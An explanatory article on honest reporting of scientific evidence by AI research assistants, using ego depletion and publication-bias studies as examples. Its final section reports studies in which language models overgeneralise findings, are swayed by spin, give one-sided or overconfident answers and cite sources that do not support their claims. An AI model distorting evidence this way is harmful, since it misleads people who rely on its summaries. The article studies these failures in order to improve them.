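# How AI research assistants can report scientific consensus, weak evidence and null results honestly

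## What would an honest answer to a scientific question contain?

An AI research assistant is a system, running on a language model, that answers scientific questions, such as whether a supplement works or whether a famous psychological effect is real. It usually does this by searching for papers and summarising them. More elaborate assistants, called deep research agents, run many searches in sequence, choose what to read and write a report with citations. These systems learn from and search a literature that over-represents positive results, because researchers and journals publish findings of an effect more readily than findings of none. Because of this publication bias, an assistant can accurately summarise every paper it finds and still mislead the person who asked.

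Ego depletion is the claim that self-control runs down with use, so someone who has just resisted a temptation will do worse at the next task that takes willpower. It is a useful example partly because the best available answer to whether this is true has changed twice.

### The early literature

The psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the theory in 1998. In the usual experiment, half the participants start with a task that demands self-control and the other half with an easy version. Everyone then does a second demanding task, and the experimenters compare the two groups on it. In the best-known early experiment, people who had to eat radishes and resist chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. *Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, a table of the studies in a later review, lists 44 participants and an effect size of 1.79 for that experiment. The effect size is Cohen's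 d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. A d of 1.79 would put the average person in the radish group below about 96% of the comparison group, which is a very large effect for psychology.

Other laboratories reported similar results, but Martin Hagger's did not. The group assumed it was doing something wrong, Hagger recalled in *Developing an open science ‘mindset’* (2021). It pooled the published experiments in *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), which covered 198 experiments from 83 studies, with 10,782 participants, and reported an average effect of d = 0.62. Hagger's team left out unpublished work because it believed peer review guaranteed quality, but this rule would also have excluded any unpublished failures like its own.

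An assistant that had read only this literature might answer:

> Yes, self-control appears to draw on a limited resource that runs down with use. A meta-analysis of 198 experiments with more than 10,000 participants found a medium-to-large effect (d = 0.62) that held across many kinds of task.

Nothing in that answer misreports a source.

### What the numbers mean

In an invented experiment, 100 people, 50 in each group, work on an impossible puzzle until they give up. The rested group lasts 1,000 seconds on average and the depleted group 950, with a standard deviation of 250 seconds. The effect size is 50 seconds, or d = 0.2.

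Another 100 people would give a somewhat different gap. The *standard error* measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to the next, and here it is also 50 seconds. The 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly −48 to 148 seconds. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated this interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The *p-value* is the chance of a gap at least this big, in either direction, if depletion had no effect. Here it is 0.32. By convention, a result has *statistical significance* when p is below 0.05, so this is a null result. It is also inconclusive, since the interval includes both no effect and a fairly large one.

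*Power* is the chance that a study will reach significance if an effect of a given size is real. If the true gap is 50 seconds, this experiment has a power of about 17%. With 400 people in each group, the standard error shrinks to about 18 seconds and power rises to about 80%. The same 50-second gap would then have an interval of 15 to 85 seconds and a p-value of about 0.005. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make depletion any stronger.

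Low power distorts the literature more when journals favour significant results. The 100-person experiment reaches significance only if it finds a gap of at least about 100 seconds, twice the true one. The experiments in the 2010 analysis averaged 54 participants, and two groups of 27 need an observed d of about 0.55 to reach significance. If journals published only significant, positive results from experiments of that size, the average published d would exceed 0.55 whatever the true effect was. This is a rough guide because the real experiments varied in size, but it suggests that selective publication could have inflated the 0.62.

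Baumeister counters in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that luck would produce as many results in the opposite direction, and almost none exist. This counts against luck only if opposite results were equally likely to be published. Still, if luck alone were responsible, researchers would have discarded about 39 attempts for every published success, which is hard to believe across 198 experiments. Either some of the effect was real or researchers had a lot of freedom in how they analysed their data, and quite possibly both.

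Three methods help deal with this. In a *systematic review*, researchers search for every study that meets criteria they stated beforehand. A *meta-analysis* averages the results of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Preregistration* means putting the hypothesis, methods and planned analysis on record in advance, so that nobody can choose the analysis by its result.

### What the replications found

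The first doubts came when Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, applied statistical corrections for missing studies to the 2010 data and found an effect no different from zero. Defenders objected in *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* that a follow-up analysis by Carter's group had replaced much of the published literature with unpublished studies from a few investigators, and that the follow-up's broadest average was still 0.43. Arguments about how to correct old data can go on for a long time, so collecting new data was a better approach, and Hagger helped do it.

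*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reports results from 23 laboratories that ran the same protocol on a total of 2,141 people. The effect size was d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. According to the magazine Discover, the study that supplied the protocol had reported d = 0.69.

Critics said the task was not typical, so the next project let specialists in ego depletion propose the tasks. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Some participants crossed out the letter "e" under awkward rules and then attempted unsolvable puzzles. Others wrote a story without using the letters A or N and then made estimates, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. The result was d = 0.06, with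 an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. This null result is informative because it rules out an effect close to 0.62 for these tasks. Only one laboratory got a significant result in the predicted direction (d = 0.54, from 82 people), and if it had run and published the study alone, its paper would have looked like another confirmation of the effect.

The 2021 study also shows what preregistration is for. The team set rules in advance for whose data to exclude, and these removed 30% of the participants. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister complains that an editor had the authors bury this result in a supplement, but it appears in the abstract. The preregistered analysis deserves more weight, and in any case 0.06 and 0.08 are practically the same, even though they fall on either side of the conventional threshold for significance.

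An assistant that had read both sets of papers would write something like this:

> The effect probably doesn't exist in the form the early papers described. Two preregistered projects, with about 4,600 participants in their main analyses, found effects close to zero (d = 0.04 and 0.06). An earlier meta-analysis reported d = 0.62, but it covered only published studies, so its estimate is probably too high.

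Until late 2025 that was a good answer. Then Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, replaced the short first task with an exhausting 30 to 40 minutes in which people had to look away from a cue. In the second task, they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

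### How an assistant arrives at an answer

A language model gets its general knowledge from training, in which developers adjust its internal parameters until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Claims that recur in that text tend to influence the model more than a correction that appeared once or twice. To answer a question, the assistant writes search queries, and a search engine ranks documents by how well they match. The assistant then reads some of them, often only the abstracts, and writes its answer from that material and what it learned in training. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) illustrates this process with a thought experiment about ego depletion. If the search returns the early papers but misses the replications, the model can write a well-cited proposal for willpower training without inventing anything, and the error comes entirely from what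 it was able to read. Chauhan did not test this on a working system, but each step is plausible.

### Three meanings of "uncertain"

An assistant could truthfully call ego depletion "uncertain" and tell the reader very little, because the word covers three different situations.

Sometimes the evidence is weak. Vohs and colleagues found a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, but the analysis was exploratory, and they advise low confidence in such findings until someone replicates them. An assistant could honestly write, "One exploratory analysis suggests that the effect is larger in people who feel more tired, but a study designed to test this is still needed."

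In other cases experts disagree, sometimes over data they all accept. Baumeister thinks the 2025 result should settle the matter. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, finds the same result about as convincing as psychology gets but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Under the original theory, a few minutes of restraint would drain a special resource. If it takes half an hour of hard work, Inzlicht argues, then researchers have found ordinary mental fatigue, and most of the thousand or so older studies remain discredited. The two also disagree about why the big replications failed. Baumeister says they mostly failed to deplete anyone. In the 2021 data, participants rated the harder task as far more effortful (d = 1.64) but only slightly more tiring (d = 0.24), which gives each side some support. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the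 Existence of Ego Depletion*, think the study cannot settle the question. An honest answer would state the point in dispute: "Researchers accept that long, demanding tasks impair later performance, but disagree about whether this is ego depletion or plain fatigue."

The third possibility is that the assistant does not know what researchers have published. Suppose its search returned nothing later than 2021. It should then write: "I found no large study after 2021, but I searched only one database and may have missed some." Writing "no later study exists" would be false, because the gap is in the assistant's search and not in the research. Chauhan's paper is sensible about missing null results, but it gives ego depletion as an example of a "known-falsified hypothesis" based on the 2016 replication. An assistant that relied on it in 2026 would be out of date and too sceptical. Unlike the other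 two kinds of uncertainty, this one can be resolved in seconds with another search.

### The parts of an honest answer

With all of this in hand, an assistant could answer the question roughly as follows:

> People do somewhat worse on a further test of self-control after 30 to 40 minutes of hard mental work (d of about 0.3). The effect is close to zero after the short tasks used in most earlier studies. The evidence on short tasks is fairly strong, because two large preregistered projects agree, while the evidence on long tasks is good but comes from one project. All of these tasks were artificial, and at least one experiment on time spent working found no depletion. Older studies report larger effects, but some null results probably went unpublished. Psychologists dispute whether the effect after long tasks is anything more than fatigue. An independent repeat of the long task would do most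 to change this answer.

An honest answer starts with the direction and size of the effect, and it reports long and short tasks separately because an average over both wouldn't describe either. Few readers have a feel for d, so everyday units help where they exist. In the 2021 study, people who had done the harder letter-crossing task gave up on the puzzles about 27 seconds sooner, out of about 17 minutes, and made about as many attempts as the other group.

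The certainty of the evidence is separate from the size of the effect. Evidence for a large effect may come from only 44 people, while a small effect can be very well established. Medical reviewers grade certainty separately, for instance on the four-step GRADE scale.

The answer also has to say whom the researchers studied and what they asked them to do. Participants in the 2021 project were 21 years old on average, and 23 of its 36 laboratories were in the United States. Baumeister and Inzlicht both mention doctors who prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on. That may well be the same phenomenon, but it is a different kind of evidence, so an assistant should not apply a laboratory figure to hospital doctors without saying so.

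An honest answer includes contrary results, even awkward ones. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* tested online whether depletion grows the longer people work at a demanding task, and found that it does not. This counts against the idea that the short experiments failed to find depletion because they were short. The answer should also include a sentence on what may be missing, since the reader can't tell that from a list of citations.

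A large new study could change the answer. Inzlicht estimates that a study using the long task needs about 320 participants. A clear null result from a new team with at least that many people would lower the estimate of the effect, and another result of 0.3 would make the effect hard to doubt. Neither would settle the dispute over fatigue. Inzlicht holds that tired people are unwilling, rather than unable, to make an effort, which suggests testing whether they recover when offered money. But Baumeister's revised theory, in which people conserve their energy before it runs out, also predicts that they will recover when offered a reward.

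## How far does the published record overstate what was found?

Nobody knows how many failed ego-depletion experiments went unpublished. Measuring the distortion directly requires a list of studies made before the results were known. A few such lists exist, mostly because regulators or funders kept them.

Results can disappear or change at several points before they reach a reader. Researchers may never write a study up, or a journal may reject the paper. In a published paper, the researchers may have replaced the outcome they set out to measure with one that looked better, or tried several analyses and kept the most favourable. The abstract may then present a null result as a success. Of these steps, rejection of null results by journals has the weakest evidence, though people often blame journals for it.

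### Studies that never reach a journal

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, traced 221 experiments from one American programme, Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences. The programme pays a survey company to run researchers' experiments on representative samples of American adults. It reviews every proposal and requires adequate statistical power, so tiny or careless studies alone do not explain the null results in its archive. The team searched for a paper from each experiment and emailed the researchers when it found none.

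Of the 48 experiments with null results, 10 (21%) were published, compared with 56 (62%) of the 91 that supported all or most of their hypotheses. Nearly all of that gap arose because researchers never wrote up 31 of the 48 null results, while they left only 4 of the 91 strong ones unwritten. Among the results that were written up, publication rates were similar, at 59% for null results and 64% for strong ones, though the null rate is based on only 17 papers.

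Franco and colleagues also received detailed replies from 26 researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen thought such results had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other projects. More worryingly, the other two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. A reader of the journals would find those small studies but not the better ones that had produced null results.

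Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, found that researchers also left null results unwritten in later experiments from the programme, but much less often. In a survey of applicants reported in their 2023 working paper, *Knowledge Production Processes*, researchers left 28% of null results unwritten, down from 65% in the earlier period. They published 46% of null results, compared with 75% of significant ones. Journals eventually accepted about four in five submissions of either kind. These similar acceptance rates don't fully rule out editorial bias against null results, since researchers presumably submit the ones they think have the best chance.

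### Outcomes that changed on the way to the journal

Medicine has a better list of the studies that were run, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state its methods in advance and later hand over the raw data. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

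| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all of these articles would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

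The 11 trials that changed verdict are examples of outcome switching. A trial has a *primary outcome*, the measure that researchers name beforehand as the main test of the treatment. In all 11, the drug failed to beat placebo significantly on that measure, and the article highlighted a different, positive result. Nine of the articles omitted the primary result. Few articles labelled a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues treated the first drug–placebo comparison in the results as the primary outcome. That involves some judgement, but the FDA's files show what each company had said it would test.

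The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA data, an inflation of about a third. When the team used the FDA's numbers for the published trials, the average was 0.37. So the missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the difference, and overly favorable reporting of the published trials accounts for the other 0.04. A more thorough search of the journals could not have corrected either part. The drugs still had an effect in the full data, where the confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 0.35.

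Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up with the same title, repeated the comparison on 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half the trials positive, and all 15 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared with their disappointing results plainly stated, compared with 11% for the older drugs (4 of 37 trials by the follow-up's count, though the original paper had 3 of 36). The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA data.

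That smaller inflation came from only two of the four drugs. Vilazodone had five unpublished negative trials, and its effect was 0.28 in the published record but 0.16 in the FDA's figures. Vortioxetine and levomilnacipran had essentially no inflation. Under a stricter rule about which doses to count, the average inflation disappeared. Reporting seems to have improved, though four drugs is a small sample.

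### Analyses chosen for their results

The other drug with inflated results was desvenlafaxine. Two of its trials found no significant benefit. Researchers published them only as a pooled analysis, with a different method for handling patients who dropped out, and the pooled result was significant. When Turner's team pooled the same trials using the original method, the effect was 0.10 (interval −0.08 to 0.28), which was not significant. The article with the pooled analysis does report the separate null results, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

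Turner's team could spot this because the FDA had the original plan, but in most fields no outsider has one. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* describes the usual methods: adding participants until the result becomes significant, making unplanned subgroup comparisons, choosing exclusion rules afterwards, and presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the data as if it had been predicted. Researchers can do much of this without meaning to deceive anyone. If someone measures five unrelated outcomes and there is no real effect on any of them, there is a 23% chance that at least one will reach significance.

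For a *registered report*, the journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, which removes most of the temptation to favour positive ones. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 ordinary psychology papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for that hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

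Choosing hypotheses well could not by itself produce a 96% rate of positive results. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need an average power of 96%, and the small experiments common in the ego-depletion literature had far less. But the comparison with registered reports was not randomised. Researchers may prefer registered reports for claims they already doubt, so the gap of 52 percentage points probably overstates the bias somewhat.

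### Spin, and what is left in the abstract

Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, looked for spin in trials whose primary outcome was null. They counted as spin any reporting that stressed a benefit despite the null result or drew attention away from that result, whatever the motive. More than 40% of the reports had spin in at least two sections of the main text, according to Global Family Doctor's *How much spin is there with nonsignificant results?*. Spin does the most damage in abstracts because many readers read only the abstract, and an assistant may do the same.

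In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined which results political scientists report in their abstracts. They used a language model to extract information from 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010. They first tested the model on articles for which they had established the correct answers, and it missed fewer details than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract and 18% reported at least one null result. Only 1.7% reported nothing but null results. Just 0.42% of abstracts claimed an informative null, meaning a result that rules out an effect large enough to matter.

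To judge whether 1.7% is low, Briggs and colleagues estimated how many null results political scientists ought to be getting. They assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses are true and that the average test has a power of 25%, a figure from earlier work on the discipline. False hypotheses still reach significance 5% of the time. The chance that a test comes out null is then

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.

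If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, the chance that all five are null is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. So if researchers reported every result, about a third of abstracts would contain only null results. To match the lower share actually observed, a study with five null results must have only about a 4% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. Across a range of assumptions, the team estimates that significant results are between ten and a hundred times as likely as null ones to enter the published record.

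That is far worse than the threefold gap in Franco's data. One likely reason is that an experiment with a grant and a reviewed proposal is harder to abandon quietly than a regression run on existing data in an afternoon. The figures also measure slightly different things, because Briggs and colleagues looked at abstracts, and a null result missing from the abstract may still be in the body of the paper. An assistant that reads only abstracts would miss it either way.

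### Why the surviving results are too large

The invented puzzle experiment with 100 participants shows how much leaving out null results inflates published effect sizes. Its true effect and standard error were both 0.2. Suppose many laboratories run it honestly but publish only significant, positive results.

The threshold for significance, about 0.39, is 0.96 standard errors above the true effect, and about 17% of the studies will exceed it by chance. The average effect in those studies is about 0.50, two and a half times the true effect. The published gap therefore averages about 125 seconds, when the true gap is 50.

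A meta-analysis of the published studies would make things worse in one respect. Pooling 17 of them gives an estimate of about 0.50 with a confidence interval from roughly 0.40 to 0.59, which looks precise and excludes the true value. Larger studies help much more than additional small ones:

| Participants per study | Standard error | Share reaching positive significance | Average effect among those |
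|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 800 | 0.07 | 81% | 0.22 |

When studies are small, a reader also can't infer much about the true effect from the published average. If the true effect were zero, 2.5% of the 100-person studies would still reach positive significance, and their published average would be 0.47. If the true effect were 0.5, about 71% would reach it, with an average of 0.60. The average for a true effect of 0.2 falls between these, at 0.50. The share of studies that reach significance varies much more, but a reader can't calculate it without knowing how many studies didn't.

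Selection is rarely this strict in practice. If researchers published 62% of significant results and 21% of the others, as in Franco's sample, the average for the 100-person studies would be about 0.27, which is still more than a third too high.

### Where the bias is smaller

Registration helps most when someone checks it. The newer antidepressant trials mostly date from after medical journals began to require advance registration and American law began to require companies to post results. The 2022 follow-up attributes much of the improvement to these rules, but notes that regulators had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

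Voluntary preregistration in political science is associated with a smaller difference. Among preregistered articles, 6.3% of abstracts report only null results and 39% report at least one null result, but 93% still report at least one significant result. Researchers who preregister may already be more willing to report null results. Across the discipline, the share of abstracts reporting only null results has barely changed since 2010, even though preregistration has become much more common.

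Large consortia should overstate their findings less. Their estimates are precise, so selective publication can't inflate them much, and a project involving dozens of laboratories is hard to leave unpublished. The two big ego-depletion replications, for example, were published with effects close to zero. Some parts of physics have a similar advantage. When a sensitive detector finds no new particle, physicists can publish an upper limit on how strongly such a particle could interact with ordinary matter, so the null result is still useful to other physicists. These are reasons to expect less bias, but direct measurements of it, like Turner's, are much harder to find for consortia and physics.

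The advantage doesn't extend to all research that uses equations. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. The review found that 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with weak versions of the standard methods.

An assistant therefore can't apply the same discount to everything it reads. Dividing published effects by 1.32 would be about right for the older antidepressants on average. That discount would be too large for vortioxetine and far too small for ego depletion after short tasks, where the effect shrank from 0.62 to about 0.05. Even among the older antidepressants, the share of trials that went unpublished ranged from 0% for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion.

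Statistical methods can estimate a separate correction for each literature, but they have to assume something about which studies are missing. One common check is a *funnel plot*, which plots each study's effect against its precision. If small studies with weak results are missing, the plot looks lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows funnel plots for the journal versions of the trials of Turner's 12 drugs. None looks lopsided in the expected way, although the bias is clear from the FDA's files. This is probably because the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients, so their absence left no visible gap among the small studies.

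## Do AI assistants exaggerate the papers they read?

Most of the AI assistants that researchers have tested add their own distortions to those already in the scientific literature. They often state findings more broadly than the papers do, and favourable wording in an abstract influences them more than it influences human experts. The size of the problem depends on the model, the task and the prompt. The most detailed experiments used models from early 2025 or before, but two studies from late 2026 found related problems in much newer models.

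### Findings stated too broadly

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Four of the models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, were popular in January 2024. The other six, tested in March 2025, included ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

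Coders marked a text's conclusion as generalised if the text stated its results in any of three ways. The first was a *generic* statement, which describes a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective". The second was a present-tense claim, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure", which is broader than a past-tense claim about the people in a trial. The third was a recommendation, which goes further than describing what happened. A summary overgeneralised if its conclusion was generalised and the original's was not.

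One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

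The results for the 100 medical abstracts, of which 20% had generalised conclusions to begin with, show how much the models differed:

| Model | Generalised conclusions, plain request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
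| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The paper's best-known result is that models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. That range covers only DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and comes from subtracting the abstracts' 20% from the figures in the table. The coders measured how broad the conclusions were and did not check whether they were true. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, therefore overgeneralises when it reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

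For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models' summaries with ones that experts had already written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. Compared with the human summaries, the models' summaries had an odds ratio of 4.85 for containing a generalised conclusion (interval 3.06 to 7.70). The odds are the number of summaries with such a conclusion divided by the number without. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages. In the table, for example, Llama 3.3's 89% is about 4.5 times the abstracts' 20%, but the odds ratio is 32. So 4.85 doesn't mean "nearly five times more likely", although the paper's abstract puts it that way. The figure also averages over models whose odds ratios ranged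 from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, so the models might have compared better with university press offices.

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they did not test this. They also didn't mention samples, doses or tense in their prompt, and an instruction to keep those details might well have worked better. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

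### Do the missing qualifiers matter?

One reasonable objection to this way of counting is that every summary leaves something out, and a lay reader usually wants to know what a finding means in general, not what happened to 400 people in 2019. Other research may also justify a broad statement. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be useful and warranted, but reply that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get what is in the text. Its authors may have kept their conclusion narrow because the evidence did not support a wider one.

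The reply is convincing for dulaglutide, where the summary drops facts that a patient would need. It is less convincing when only the tense changes. With the plain request, the four older models overgeneralised 23, 41, 43 and 10 of the 200 abstracts. These counts exactly match the number of each model's summaries that moved from past to present tense, so a change of tense seems to have been enough to count as overgeneralisation. In one example, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that drinking coffee "does not significantly increase" irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, where the abstract said it "did not result in" significantly more of them, and few readers would act differently because of that change.

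In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how much such wording affects readers. They recruited 192 lay people, none with more than an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees. Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine and rated, on a five-point scale, how broadly each one applied. Some sentences were generic ("statins reduce…"), some were in the past tense and some had a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Different participants saw the same conclusion in different forms.

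Readers rated the past-tense versions as applying less broadly than the generic ones, but only by 0.36 points. Hedges lowered the rating by 0.30. Readers' backgrounds mattered about as much as the wording. Psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than lay people's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. Experts in unrelated fields did not clearly differ from lay people, so knowing a particular field's weaknesses may matter more than having an advanced degree.

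This partly answers the objection about lay readers. These readers interpret generic sentences more broadly than the specialists who write them, so they need the qualifiers more. But they also interpret past-tense sentences quite broadly, so switching tense would probably not protect them much. Saying who took part and for how long seems more promising, though the experiment did not test it. Cautious wording need not make a claim less credible, since readers found past-tense statements slightly more credible than generic ones.

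Peters and colleagues also gave the sentences to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. Both models rated the conclusions as more broadly applicable than lay people did (by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek) and as more credible (by 1.05 and 0.69 points). When asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium-sized effect, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose a bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek mostly agreed with the humans. Fifty runs of one model are a poor substitute for 50 different people, and rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary. Still, the ratings are consistent with the broad summaries in the earlier experiment.

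### Abstracts with and without spin

Comparing a summary with the paper's abstract can't reveal spin already in the abstract. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such spin misleads models.

Yun's team gave 22 models released up to 2024 two versions of 30 cancer trial abstracts. The original abstracts were worded favourably although the primary outcome was null. Boutron's group had rewritten each one for a 2014 experiment on human experts, removing the spin, keeping the length about the same and replacing treatment names with labels such as "treatment A". The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10.

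On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for the experts in 2014. All 22 models, including the specialised medical ones, were more susceptible to spin than the experts.

Many of the models could still recognise spin when asked about it directly. Their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even the models with accuracy above 80% were swayed by spin more than the experts were when rating the treatments.

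The 3.38 points may not all be a mistake, because removing spin sometimes meant restoring results that the original abstract had left out. In one trial, doctors added a new technique to the standard examination for precancerous changes in the cervix. The abstract with spin highlighted women with mildly abnormal test results, among whom the detection rate was 14.4% with the new technique and 11.4% without it. The neutral version gave the rates for all the women, 21.8% and 19.9%, which did not differ significantly. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the version with spin and 3 for the neutral one. Some drop is reasonable because the neutral version contains worse news, but human experts' ratings changed far less when they compared the same kind of pairs.

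Yun and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the effect. Telling the models correctly whether an abstract contained spin cut the average gap from 3.38 to 1.94 points, though nobody can supply that label in ordinary use. Giving each model its own earlier verdict cut the gap only to 2.59. The best method was a single prompt that told the model to look for spin before rating the treatment, which cut the gap to 1.14. In the cervical trial, GPT-4o Mini's ratings fell to 4 and 2.

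The team then repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o and no human ratings for comparison. The gap was smaller, at 1.99 points. Giving the models their own verdicts made no difference, and the combined prompt helped less than before. The models' susceptibility to spin seems to extend beyond cancer research, but the prompt that worked best on the first 30 pairs does not reliably correct it.

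Spin also carried over into plain-language summaries. The 22 models rewrote the cancer abstracts for a reader about ten years old, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o Mini and a medical model rated the summaries. Three of the ratings they gave each summary were on average 2.5 to 4.3 points higher if the source abstract contained spin. Spin in the original abstracts had a similar effect, so it isn't clear that simplifying them made the spin stronger. No lay people rated the summaries.

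### Questions that assume an answer

People's questions to an assistant often reveal the answer they expect. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked nine public search assistants and deep research agents leading questions on 168 topics from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral towards the view implied by the question. The results are as of August 2025.

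An answer counted as *one-sided* if it lacked either supporting or opposing statements. It counted as *overconfident* if it was one-sided and also scored five out of five for a confident tone.

| Deep research agent | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% |
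| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Copilot's answers were almost always one-sided but never overconfident, so an assistant can word its claims cautiously and still leave out one side of the argument. Perplexity's ordinary search mode was one-sided on more than 83% of the questions and used very confident language in over 90% of its answers.

The one-sidedness measure is crude because a long answer passes if it contains a single sentence on the other side, and an answer that only corrects a false premise fails. The figures therefore show how often assistants present only one side, which does not always misrepresent the evidence. Detecting false balance, the opposite risk, requires a different test.

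Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also checked whether the sources each assistant listed supported the relevant statements in its answers. Among the deep research agents, the share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. These figures are less reliable than the ones on tone because a language model did the checking, its verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62), and it could not read about 15% of the linked pages.

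### Health questions designed to mislead

The most alarming figure, that half of chatbot answers were problematic, comes from a study that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in BMJ Open in April 2026. The team tested the chatbots in February 2025, so they were more than a year old by publication. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, ten on each of five topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly steer a lay person towards an ineffective treatment or towards harm.

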